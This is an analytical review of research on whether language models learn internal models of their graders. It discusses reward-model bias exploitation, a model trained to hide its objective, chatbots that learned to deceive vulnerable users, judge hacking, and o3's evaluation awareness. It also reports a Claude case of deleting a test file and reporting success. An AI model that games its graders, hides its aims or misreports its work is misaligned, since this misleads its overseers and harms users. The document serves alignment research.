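Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came close to directly testing the view's prediction on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these biases. After training on the documents, Haiku assigned an average probability of 90% to the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the biases, up from 42%.

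Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. To make examples, they told the document-trained model to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan in a hidden scratchpad, then deleted the instruction and the planning and trained on what was left. They also removed every conversation in which, according to a classifier, a held-out bias could have applied. One held-out bias was that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain a color word, so the researchers removed all the Spanish answers. They then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a simulated reward model that rewarded only the 47 biases.

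The table shows how often the model exploited the held-out biases when it had the chance. The margins of error are 2 to 4 points.

| | Not trained to exploit biases | Trained to exploit the other 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 17% | 20% |
| With the documents | 20% | 45% |

Neither the documents nor the training had much effect alone, but together they raised the rate by 28 points. One would expect this if the documents gave the model knowledge that it hardly used until training on 47 biases led it to use what it had learned about the five held-out ones. Results were similar with two other sets of held-out biases.

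Knowledge and use are less separate than they appear in the table, because learning what graders like can change a model's behavior a little even before anyone rewards that behavior. During the document training, Marks and colleagues put a marker in front of each document, which kept the knowledge from affecting ordinary chats. Without the marker, the documents alone made the model exploit the biases more often.

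A more serious worry is that the classifier missed a few examples in which the model exploited a held-out bias, and that the documents only made it easier to learn from those examples. To check, Marks and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and went straight from the documents to reinforcement learning. Exploitation of the held-out biases still rose. The simulated reward model gave no points for those biases, but it could still give points to an answer that combined one of them with one of the 47 it did reward. Marks and colleagues think it more likely that the model associated both groups of biases with pleasing reward models.

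They also tested biases that appeared nowhere in the documents. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer a certain feature, such as code blocks or the word "riveting", and the user asked about a different article. In other versions, the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. Haiku originally followed the preference almost equally often whether the article attributed it to reward models or to one of the other groups. Over the later training, it came to follow the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models.

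A version of Haiku that had the later training but never saw the documents also shifted toward the reward models' preferences, though less strongly. It had to rely mainly on what Haiku had already learned about reward models, so this may be the study's closest example of reusing ordinary pretrained knowledge. Marks and colleagues aren't sure why it happened and suggest it may be related to a general decline in answer quality. By accident, 44 of the roughly 70,000 imitation examples still contained planning about reward models, which could also have contributed.

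### Looking for the grader inside

Marks and colleagues asked four teams who knew nothing about the finished model's training to investigate it. The three teams with the training data all discovered that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models. The team with no access to the data or the weights failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes, who gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the SAE features that became active. One of these features was most active on the invented documents, and the researcher worked out the rest by reading them.

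The SAE feature might have responded only to text about AI behavior, though at first it seemed to have uncovered hidden knowledge. This possibility arises because Marks and colleagues later searched the training data for the same sentence with a small text-matching model that had no access to Haiku, and one of the invented documents came up 20th.

Other findings are harder to explain in this way. One reward-model feature was also active when the assistant gave the atomic number of gold or added a rhyme about having written a poem, although neither text mentioned AI training. In 100 ordinary chats, two such features were active on 96% and 91% of the tokens that open the assistant's turn. A feature that is active in nearly every chat gives the model little information about which grader is present. It seems more like a fixed part of how the model represents the assistant. *On the Biology of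 a Large Language Model* (2025) similarly examines a model trained to exploit errors in its training process, and locates the mechanisms within the model's representation of its assistant character.

The reward-model features pass only part of the intervention test. They were among the features with the largest effects on whether the model exploited a bias, including held-out biases. But for some biases, strengthening the feature made the behavior less likely, and Marks and colleagues don't know why.

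Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave automated auditors an NLA for the same model. The auditors could find the cause of the model's behavior even when neither they nor the NLA had access to the invented documents. This is better evidence that the information was in the model, because the NLA couldn't have learned it from the documents when it was trained.

### The replication on Llama

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents, but used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer was the one that exploited more biases. DPO substantially increased exploitation of the held-out biases as well as the rewarded ones.

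Plain imitation of the preferred answers instead made the model exploit the held-out biases less often than it had after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some conversations in which the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. A model that imitates those answers learns to leave the bias out. DPO avoids this problem because it trains the model only on the difference between two answers, and both leave the bias out. If they are right, a detail of the training method can make two models with the same knowledge about graders differ in whether they use it.

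The replication was weaker on new biases described in the prompt. Llama became only slightly more likely to follow a taste because it belonged to reward models, and the margins of error largely overlapped. In Haiku, this effect had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined Llama with an SAE that other researchers had trained on the original model, before it had seen the invented documents. One feature, number 30277, was active both on those documents and where the trained model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population, adding a needless decimal place or telling the user to vote. This comes close to showing that training put an existing feature to a new use. But in the original model, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, as well as to text about machine learning, so it may have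 had little to do with graders before the training. Sheshadri and colleagues also don't report steering with it.

### Whose preference it is

Hoffend followed up on the replication in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*. In the last round of training, Sheshadri and colleagues had taught Llama to hide its objective when questioned. Hoffend compared how active certain SAE features were on answers that hid the objective and on answers that revealed it. The table shows the average difference after each training stage for two features associated with deflecting questions.

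| Feature | After the documents | After training to exploit biases | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |

So the model showed signs of deflection only when someone had trained it to deflect. According to the invented documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to the influence of reward-model errors, so a model that had connected everything it knew about graders to its behavior should have started hiding its objective without further training. Haiku didn't do so either. After the imitation stage, it still discussed the biases in 39% of its answers to prompts designed to expose it, and the rate fell to 3% only after reinforcement learning against such answers. Training seems to have connected the model's knowledge of graders to its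 behavior on recipes and poems better than to its answers about itself.

Hoffend also tested whether the model's compliance depended on whose preference it was given. Each prompt stated one of five new preferences, such as bullet points over paragraphs, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. With 750 samples for each group, the model complied 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. This suggests that the model was following instructions regardless of whether they were attributed to reward models.

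Hoffend's study is the work of one independent researcher, and its measurements are coarse. The code counts an answer as using bullet points if it has more than three line breaks, and as mentioning historical figures if the digits 16, 17 or 18 appear anywhere in it. The study had no comparison group without a stated preference, so many answers might have counted as compliant anyway. Two of the rates are exactly 600 out of 750, which would also result if four of the five detectors fired on every answer and the fifth never did. In that case, the measurements could not have shown a real difference between the groups.

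Even with better detectors, the experiment would test compliance rather than representation, as Hoffend acknowledges. A model could represent reward models and peer reviewers quite differently and still satisfy both. A more informative prompt would make their preferences conflict, so that the model could satisfy only one.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The main objection to using these experiments as evidence for the view is that the researchers deliberately supplied the knowledge. Few real graders have half a million documents describing their weaknesses. Marks and colleagues' results therefore show that training can use knowledge from text, but not how often it does so when nobody has planted that knowledge.

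The documents may also have supplied part of the connection. Besides the biases, they described language models that had learned to exploit them, and a craze for AI-written recipes with chocolate where it didn't belong. A model then trained on 47 of the behaviors could infer that it is one of the language models in the documents, and show the other five behaviors because such models do. It would still be reusing something learned from text, but that would be a description of itself rather than a model of its grader. Haiku's selective response to new reward-model preferences counts against this explanation, because the articles in those prompts also attributed the same preferences to other groups. The explanation remains possible for Llama, which made little distinction between reward models and the other groups.

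Some reward models have strange preferences that are unlikely to appear in pretraining text. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports a reward model that scored an answer higher when it had extra spaces between the words. A language model may have a concept of a reward model and still have no reason to associate it with extra spaces. It would have to learn the preference from the rewards, and it could get the same rewards through a habit of adding spaces, without any belief about the grader. The view is more plausible for preferences that people often write about, such as a preference for confident answers or flattery, because the model could have learned both the concept of the grader and what the grader rewards before training against the grader began.

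## Whether evaluators vary enough to be worth modeling

All four views are compatible with the idea that fixed habits may be enough to do well against a fixed evaluator. They differ on how often the evaluator is fixed in real training. A model might face evaluators that reward different things, that react to what it does, or that it has to identify from clues. A model with only one set of habits would then miss some reward.

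We can put a number on that loss. Suppose grader $i$ scores a share $w_i$ of the answers and gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the reward $r_i(x,y)$. A policy that can't tell the graders apart does best by choosing the answer with the highest average reward. A policy that can always tell chooses the best answer for each grader. The difference between them is

$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i \max_y r_i(x,y) \;-\; \max_y \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

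Suppose some graders give one point for a flat answer and none for a hedged one, and the rest do the reverse. $V$ is then the share of graders in the minority, which is 0.5 if they are evenly split and 0.02 if one in fifty disagrees. If all graders have the same favorite answer, $V$ is zero, even if some like it much more than others. To gain anything from $V$, a policy also needs some clue about who is grading. Without one, it is in effect training against a single grader with average tastes.

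If a system doesn't need to represent anything, training should produce fixed habits when $V$ is near zero and triggered habits when it is larger, and the triggers should fail on unfamiliar graders. If success implies a model, a policy that does well with graders it can tell apart must have a different internal state for each, though that state could be just a label. On the compression view, a general procedure should replace the triggers once the number of graders passes the break-even point, and it should also work on new graders. On the reuse view, a language model should need little training to suit an unfamiliar grader if people have written about what such graders like.

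### Cooks with different partners

Some of the best evidence that variety can produce a model comes from a cooperative game. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn reward for each soup they deliver. Each agent was a generic recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its only rewards were for delivering soup and, early in training, for some intermediate steps. Neither its design nor its reward explicitly required it to keep track of its partner.

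The partners differed in how fast they could do two tasks, adding ingredients and serving soup. For each task, a partner had to wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions. The agent couldn't see these numbers, but at every step it could decide which task its partner should work on, so it benefited from finding out what the partner was good at.

After training, the researchers recorded the agent's memory while it worked with 46 partners in five kitchens, and they trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each task from this memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode and became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner. They were less accurate for an agent that had trained with a single partner, and least accurate for one that had trained with the full range of partners but couldn't choose their tasks.

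This last result suggests that variety alone isn't enough. The partners differed as much as before, but the agent could do much less in response, so $V$ was presumably lower. The comparison isn't perfect, because this agent saw a different pattern of work after the researchers switched its partner from one task to the other halfway through.

The probes became more accurate over time even for the agent that had trained with one partner and had no reason to model others. A recurrent network's memory keeps traces of its recent input, which here included the partner moving quickly or slowly. Li and colleagues' check would rule out information that a probe could get straight from the input, but the researchers here compared their probes only with probes trained on random numbers, which doesn't rule it out. The difference between the agents is therefore better evidence than the fact that the probes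 worked.

The agent also did well with unfamiliar partners. The waiting times in these tests were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps, so most combinations included a speed it had never encountered. It delivered more soup than the single-partner agent or an agent without memory, and it tended to give partners the task they were faster at. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent with partners whose speeds sometimes changed during an episode. Halfway through an episode, they then replaced a partner who was good with ingredients with one who was good at serving. The agent changed the partner's main task to match, its rate of production recovered, and its memory came to resemble its memory in episodes where the partner had been good at serving throughout.

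They also trained "blind" agents, which could perceive only their own position, their orientation and whatever they were holding, so they had to judge a partner's competence from what happened when they acted. The blind agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for an agent that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. They are a little like a language model that never observes its grader directly, except that they can still learn about their partner before the episode ends.

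One detail from the appendix fits the view that the agent need not represent anything. The agent had to wait two steps between actions. When the researchers made it faster, it learned a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone.

### From cooperation to deception

Modeling the target helps an agent cooperate with it or deceive it under the same two conditions. Some hidden property of the target must affect which action works best, and the agent must get evidence of that property while it can still use it. Neither condition requires the agent and the target to share a goal.

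But speed is part of a partner's behavior, while deceiving someone usually depends on what they believe or can observe. An agent could represent speed without being able to represent a mistaken belief. The agent in the kitchen also had hundreds of steps in which to watch its partner, while a language model often gets one grade after it has finished. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't run the intervention test of altering the agent's memory to see whether its choices changed. They suggest a similar experiment, giving an agent the memory from an earlier episode with the same partner. For each kitchen, they kept only the best of five training runs, so the results describe successful agents but don't show how often training produces them.

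*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied targets with competing interests. Its agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent. The rest were against simple opponents with fixed probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, and the agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it had.

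An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to work out which strategy it was facing and switch to the best reply within a single game. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt, so that the first agent cooperated on unfair terms. Agents ended up cooperating with each other when they trained against the full mixture of opponents, but defecting when they trained only against another learning agent or received a description of each opponent at the start.

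So agents that had to identify their opponents learned to do so. Extortion is closer to deception than cooking is, because it depends on how the target responds. However, the extorting agent had played only one frozen opponent, so a fixed strategy suited to that opponent might have been enough. The evidence is also about behavior, and one of the two training methods had a model built in, a network trained to predict the opponent's moves and used to choose actions. Agents trained by a standard method without this network also learned to cooperate.

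More variety doesn't always lead to more modeling. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trained a single agent to cooperate with increasingly large pools of partners. With a small pool, it did about as well as a system that explicitly inferred the partner's intentions and chose a specialist policy to match. With a large pool, it struggled to adapt and settled on one general policy for all partners. This fits poorly with the compression view, which predicts that a larger pool will favor inference. The reason may be that one general policy is probably easier to find through training.

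### Users who reward encouragement

Language models can learn to treat people differently even when very few of them reward the behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chat models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by a second language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chat model to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

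The models trained in four environments. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling or drug use. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users gave low ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error. In a third, users asked whether to try something harmful, and in the last they asked political questions that revealed their opinions. Over several rounds, the models learned to encourage the temptations, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, play down risks, and agree with extreme opinions.

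At first, all the therapy users rewarded encouragement. The researchers then made most of them rate responsible advice higher. They called the others "gameable", because a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means, and gave them profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while advising the rest properly. It couldn't have memorized individual users, because no two conversations began with the same message.

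The 2% figure shows that training can produce different treatment even when $V$ is not large, but not that the model understood what made these users different. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of user, Williams and colleagues changed the clues.

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear signs in the message, with no profile | The model learned faster than with profiles that suggested gullibility |
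| Subtle signs in the message, with no profile | It struggled with one exchange but had no trouble with two |
| A liking for red instead of blue | It learned faster than with profiles that suggested gullibility |
| Nothing in the opening message | It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others |

### Telling users apart without modeling their minds

The result with colors shows that the model needs little information about people. No sensible theory of human minds would predict that people who like red want a chatbot to encourage their gambling, so the model had to learn that connection from the ratings. A triggered habit, such as "encourage people who mention red things", would be enough to produce the result.

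Different treatment does show that the model's internal state carries information about the user. Take the users whose opening messages were the same. With $U$ for the kind of user and $B$ for whether the model acts harmfully, the mutual information is

$$I(U,B) = H(B) - H(B \mid U) \approx 0.998 - 0.767 = 0.23 \text{ bits}$$

The model's behavior can depend on the user only through its internal state, so that state must carry at least 0.23 bits about which kind of user is present, out of the one bit needed to identify the kind exactly. This lower bound holds for any mechanism that produces the same behavior, including a single switch.

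The task also required only a switch. A phrase in the rating model's instructions set each simulated user's attitude to encouragement, for instance by specifying that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend. The phrase had two versions, so a perfect policy needed only one bit of information about the user's attitude. As at Yamin and colleagues' fork, it would be enough to label the user and learn a fixed response to each label. An experiment with so little to model can't show whether training against real people, whose reactions depend on many things, would produce a richer model.

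To show that the model represents the user's mind, an experiment would need users whose reactions follow from their beliefs in ways that training never covered. For example, the profile could say that a user who likes red has just lost money by following the chatbot's advice and now distrusts encouragement. A model that had only learned to encourage users who like red would still encourage this one, while a model that predicted the user's reaction would not.

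Some of Williams and colleagues' findings suggest that the model learned more than a list of triggers. Harmful behavior carried over to topics the model had not trained on, and in some cases to other environments. For example, a model that had learned to give bad advice also lied about failed bookings. But a broad habit of saying whatever avoids disappointment would explain this without an internal model of any particular user.

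Williams and colleagues also had one model write out its reasoning before it replied, with instructions to question its own motives repeatedly. With gameable users, it often mentioned their dependence on its guidance and usually defended the harmful advice as being for their own good. Training had not included this written reasoning, and they doubt that it reflects how the model chose its replies. They didn't look at the model's activations.

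On the reuse view, it is surprising that Llama learned faster from colors than from gullibility, because it must have read far more about gullible people and flattery than about the temptations of people who like red. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, so it rarely produced the behavior that training would have rewarded. If so, the model did reuse something it had learned about people, but this initially protected gullible users.

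### Many graders for one model

Developers now train a single model against many graders. Unit tests may score its code, a second model may check its medical advice against a rubric (a list of criteria), and people may rate its conversation. This variety seems to make graders worth modeling.

The kind of grader often depends on the kind of task. If tests always score code and people always rate essays, a policy can learn to make tests pass on one and to sound confident on the other just by recognizing the task, which it has to do anyway. Individual raters are harder to model because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model generally has no information about the particular person who will rate its answer. It can learn only what works on raters on average. The case for modeling the grader is strongest where similar tasks have different graders and something in the prompt shows which one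 applies.

Most of the recent experiments change the grader only between training runs, so each policy trains against one grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one policy with a grader that agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82% of the time and another with a grader that agreed 92% of the time. The policy with the weaker grader peaked at step 200, while the other improved until training ended. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared 12 judge-policy pairs and found that policies fooled the more accurate judges less deeply. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) counts a policy as catering to its training judge if that judge increasingly overrates it compared with a stronger judge from another model family. These experiments measure how closely a policy's behavior fits its grader's mistakes, but either a habit or an internal model of the grader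 could produce that fit.

Yue and Vance (2026) looked more closely at what a policy learns from a single grader in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 runs, they trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point. Some graders were language models that judged answers without seeing the correct ones. The researchers made these graders strict enough to accept only about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

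The strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 89 to 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, depending on the judge, but only 1 to 6% of present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused. Only twelve of the 750 training questions were about former states whose capitals the model knew. In runs where the researchers set the verdicts on those twelve by hand, the model refused 31% of questions about former states not in the training questions if they rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% if they rejected four, and 97% if they rejected all twelve.

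The trained Llama's refusal rates did not match its judge's rejection rates. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while Llama refused 89% of the first group and 5% of the second. The scoring rule explains much of this difference. Answering scores better on average than refusing only if the judge accepts more than half the time, and this judge accepted 16% of correct answers in the first group and 54% in the second. A policy based only on these two rates should refuse the first group and answer the second, which is nearly what Llama did.

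Even though the judge was fixed, Llama would have scored higher with a detailed model of it. If Llama could have predicted each verdict and answered only when the judge would accept, it would have averaged 0.58 points on the former capitals it knew, compared with 0.50 for refusing them all. On present-day capitals it would have averaged 0.77, compared with 0.54 for answering them all. Training instead produced a rule about categories. This fits the view that nothing need be represented better than the others, although the verdicts may have been too hard for a model of this size to predict.

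Adding judges made little difference. With a majority vote of five, made equally strict, the two models still lost 85% and 95% of the former capitals, because the judges mostly doubted the same answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the average score from four evaluators, one of which was the model itself. Eventually the average score kept rising while the number of correct answers fell, and the model seemed to have found strategies that worked across the evaluators. In both experiments the graders shared weaknesses, and voting or averaging gave the policy only one combined grade, as a single grader would.

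EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a better test of the compression view. Its coding problems come with 26 kinds of faulty grader, such as one that accepts a solution containing a particular comment. The problem descriptions include hints from which a model can in principle work out the grader's weakness. After fine-tuning on some of these exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models more often used exploits held out from training, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Qwen models did so only when asked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that training models to hack rewards made their choices depend more on what they believed the grader preferred.

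Memorizing triggers for the exploits in training wouldn't have helped with the new ones, so the GPT-OSS models must have learned something more general, perhaps a procedure for working out what the current grader checks. But because the prompts contained hints, the models may simply have learned to find suspicious clues and follow them, which would also work on unfamiliar exploits. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, for example, a version of OpenAI's o3 followed a hint about its reward that it first had to decode from Brainfuck, a deliberately obscure programming language. Adding equally suspicious hints that describe a weakness the grader plainly doesn't have could separate the two explanations. A model that only follows clues would use these hints, while one that works out what the grader checks would ignore them.

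## Whether grader representations grow during training

If optimization against graders instills a model of them, that model should become easier to find as training goes on, mainly where knowing about the grader raises the score. Developers can check this by running the same measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such measurements since March 2026, and the trends differ.

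If a system doesn't need to represent anything to score well, its score can keep improving while representations of graders stay rare. If success or compression produces an internal model of the grader, that model should appear during training, probably after the system learns the easiest habits. If the system reuses a concept it already has, training should mostly change how often it applies that concept.

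It is hard to tell these apart, because the published measurements mostly count how often a model thinks about graders. A rising count could mean that training has created a representation, or that an existing one is active more often. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 2% of its answers, and those answers score $d$ points higher than the rest. As with the toy policy, the optimal policy under the standard penalty multiplies the odds of such reasoning by $e^{d/\beta}$. To reach 20.6%, a figure that comes up below, the odds have to grow by a factor of 12.7:

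$$\frac{0.206/0.794}{0.02/0.98} \approx 12.7 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad d = \beta \ln 12.7 \approx 2.5\,\beta$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, an advantage of about 0.13 points is enough. Training could therefore produce a large increase without teaching the model anything new about graders.

### Reasoning about graders in o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety or alignment training. The researchers used an automated monitor to search o3's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

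They were looking for metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the scenario, such as guesses about hidden tests or about whether someone is monitoring the model's actions. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guesses can be wrong. Metagaming is broader than grader awareness because it includes reasoning about monitors that might catch a forbidden action but may not score anything. It is also broader than evaluation awareness, which is the belief that the current situation is a test.

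During training, the share of samples in which o3 said it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on actual alignment tests. o3 hadn't trained on alignment environments, so no grader could have rewarded it for recognizing these tests. The share stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks, which suggests that o3 wasn't just starting to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task, and OpenAI has also seen it rise in more recent training runs.

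Longer reasoning, which would contain more remarks of every kind, doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In one test, Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly the same. The test strongly pushes the model toward a goal and then has it record values above a permitted limit. The model could falsify these values to avoid a penalty.

In another test, the model answers questions after being told that it is in an evaluation. In the standard version, a score above a threshold blocks the model's deployment, so the model has a reason to underperform. In the reversed version, a score below the same threshold blocks deployment. Over training, o3 came to reason about the evaluation much more often in the standard version but not in the reversed one, and this held for many definitions of evaluation awareness. Because the model is told about the evaluation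 in both versions, getting better at recognizing tests can't explain the difference. The result fits the prediction that awareness grows where it could affect a decision. But answering well conflicts with being deployed only in the standard version, so o3 may instead have learned to think harder about conflicts.

The most direct evidence about graders is that, as training went on, o3 more often reasoned explicitly about reward and searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. In one test, o3 filled in a private survey and then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it upgrades if its answers looked too power-seeking. Over training, o3 considered a wider range of ideas about what the environment rewarded. This looks more like a general procedure for guessing what a grader wants than a stored fact about one grader, which wouldn't produce that range. The compression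 view predicts such a procedure when graders vary. However, o3's rate of misaligned actions in this test ended close to where it began, so the extra reasoning may have had little effect on what it did.

OpenAI found that o3's rate of successful reward hacking in its training environments stayed very low while this awareness grew. That counts somewhat against the idea that awareness grows because it helps a model exploit its graders. Reasoning about a grader can also help a model complete a task legitimately. If a coding task leaves a requirement vague, a model that reasons about what the hidden tests probably check is more likely to meet it.

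o3's vocabulary changed as well. It increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing or scoring it, and the researchers noticed this only after a lot of manual reading. A search for the word "grader" would have missed it. In the five tests they studied most closely, o3 also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Redwood Research is a real AI safety organization, so at least some of what o3 used in thinking about its evaluators came from reading, as the reuse view predicts.

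### What later training changed

o3 had further training, including alignment training, before its release. The table compares how often it metagamed at a late checkpoint of the earlier stretch and after release.

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions with a reason to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

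The drop in Log Falsification is hard to interpret because misaligned actions in that test also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI offers two explanations and can't yet distinguish them. o3 may have learned to behave well for good reasons and stopped considering the grader, or it may still consider the grader without writing it down.

The rate barely changed on the impossible coding task and more than doubled on the questions, where misaligned actions also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%. This is weak evidence that later training did not teach o3 to keep quiet about graders in general, since that should have lowered the rate in all three tests. o3 could still have learned to keep quiet only in situations like Log Falsification. Or a model that records the true values without hesitation may have no decision left for a grader to influence. These explanations imply different things about the network's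 internal states, but they would produce the same written reasoning.

Metagaming is rare outside tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures come from different models and are in different units, so they can't be used to infer a trend.

### Unverbalized awareness in Claude

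Anthropic has looked for grader awareness in activations as well as in writing. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's testing, calls unverbalized grader awareness rare and presents two cases. One is the transcript in which the model set a variable to indicate that it hadn't used macros. In the other, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one, and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

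In the second case, the model never wrote about grading, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. But the prompt had told the model what most of its reward depended on, so this evidence might fail Li and colleagues' check on the input.

In June, Anthropic published a more systematic study in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same network with different safeguards. It covered coding environments used in training. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had a judge mark any description that suggested grader awareness. A Claude model then read the marked descriptions with the surrounding text and a summary of the task, and decided whether the transcript showed unverbalized awareness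 and, if so, whether it was nominal or exploitative. Nominal awareness is only awareness that a grader exists, while exploitative awareness includes thinking about how the grader will interpret the model's actions.

Anthropic also divided the environments by the risk that a model would exploit a model-based grader to get more reward. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the rates from the card's charts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

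| Environments | Grader awareness | Exploitative awareness |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of grader hacking | 24% | 6% |
| Low risk of grader hacking | 3% | 0.5% |

Awareness was eight times as common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness was twelve times as common. The researchers also found little of it in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model.

To check the NLA, they built probes from pairs of short prompts. They recorded the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of versions that added, for example, that the Assistant was in a training episode and a language model would grade its style. The difference between the two activations gives a direction $v$. For an activation $h$ from a transcript, and the average $\bar h$ of all the activations they collected, the probe's score is

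$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \bar h)\cdot v}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert \,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the activation differs from the average in exactly the direction of $v$, and 0 if the difference is perpendicular to $v$. Scores were higher in the high-risk environments. Within those environments, they were also higher for transcripts that the NLA method had classified as grader-aware.

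The comparison between environments could partly reflect differences in their prompts, because Anthropic used features of the prompts in deciding which environments were high-risk. A probe built from sentences about training episodes may respond to anything that resembles a training episode. The comparison within the high-risk environments is less prone to this problem, though prompts vary there too.

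Awareness also grew across snapshots of the model, mainly in the high-risk environments. Nominal and exploitative awareness, as measured by the NLA, both rose there, and a monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged more episodes. The monitor looked for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task, which could be a sign that the model was imagining what a grader would want.

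This is the closest match so far to the prediction that training instills a model of the grader when the grader can be exploited. But nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness, even though merely believing that a grader exists shouldn't raise the score. That growth may be a by-product of seeing many similar tasks, or the model may have used the belief in places the 50 tokens didn't cover. The results also come from a different version of Mythos 5. The researchers warn that the differences could change the results significantly, and they aren't confident that the final model's training followed the same course.

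### A flat rate in the next model

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a different trend. The trend is in verbalized awareness, where the model's own text mentions a grader or reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read full transcripts from reinforcement learning and classified each as grader-aware or not. A transcript didn't count if its prompt had already described the grading.

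Most long agentic coding episodes were already grader-aware at the start of reinforcement learning. The researchers separated agentic coding from other tasks and long episodes from short ones, and found that the rate of grader awareness stayed fairly constant in all four groups across six equal parts of the training run. In environments meant to train alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

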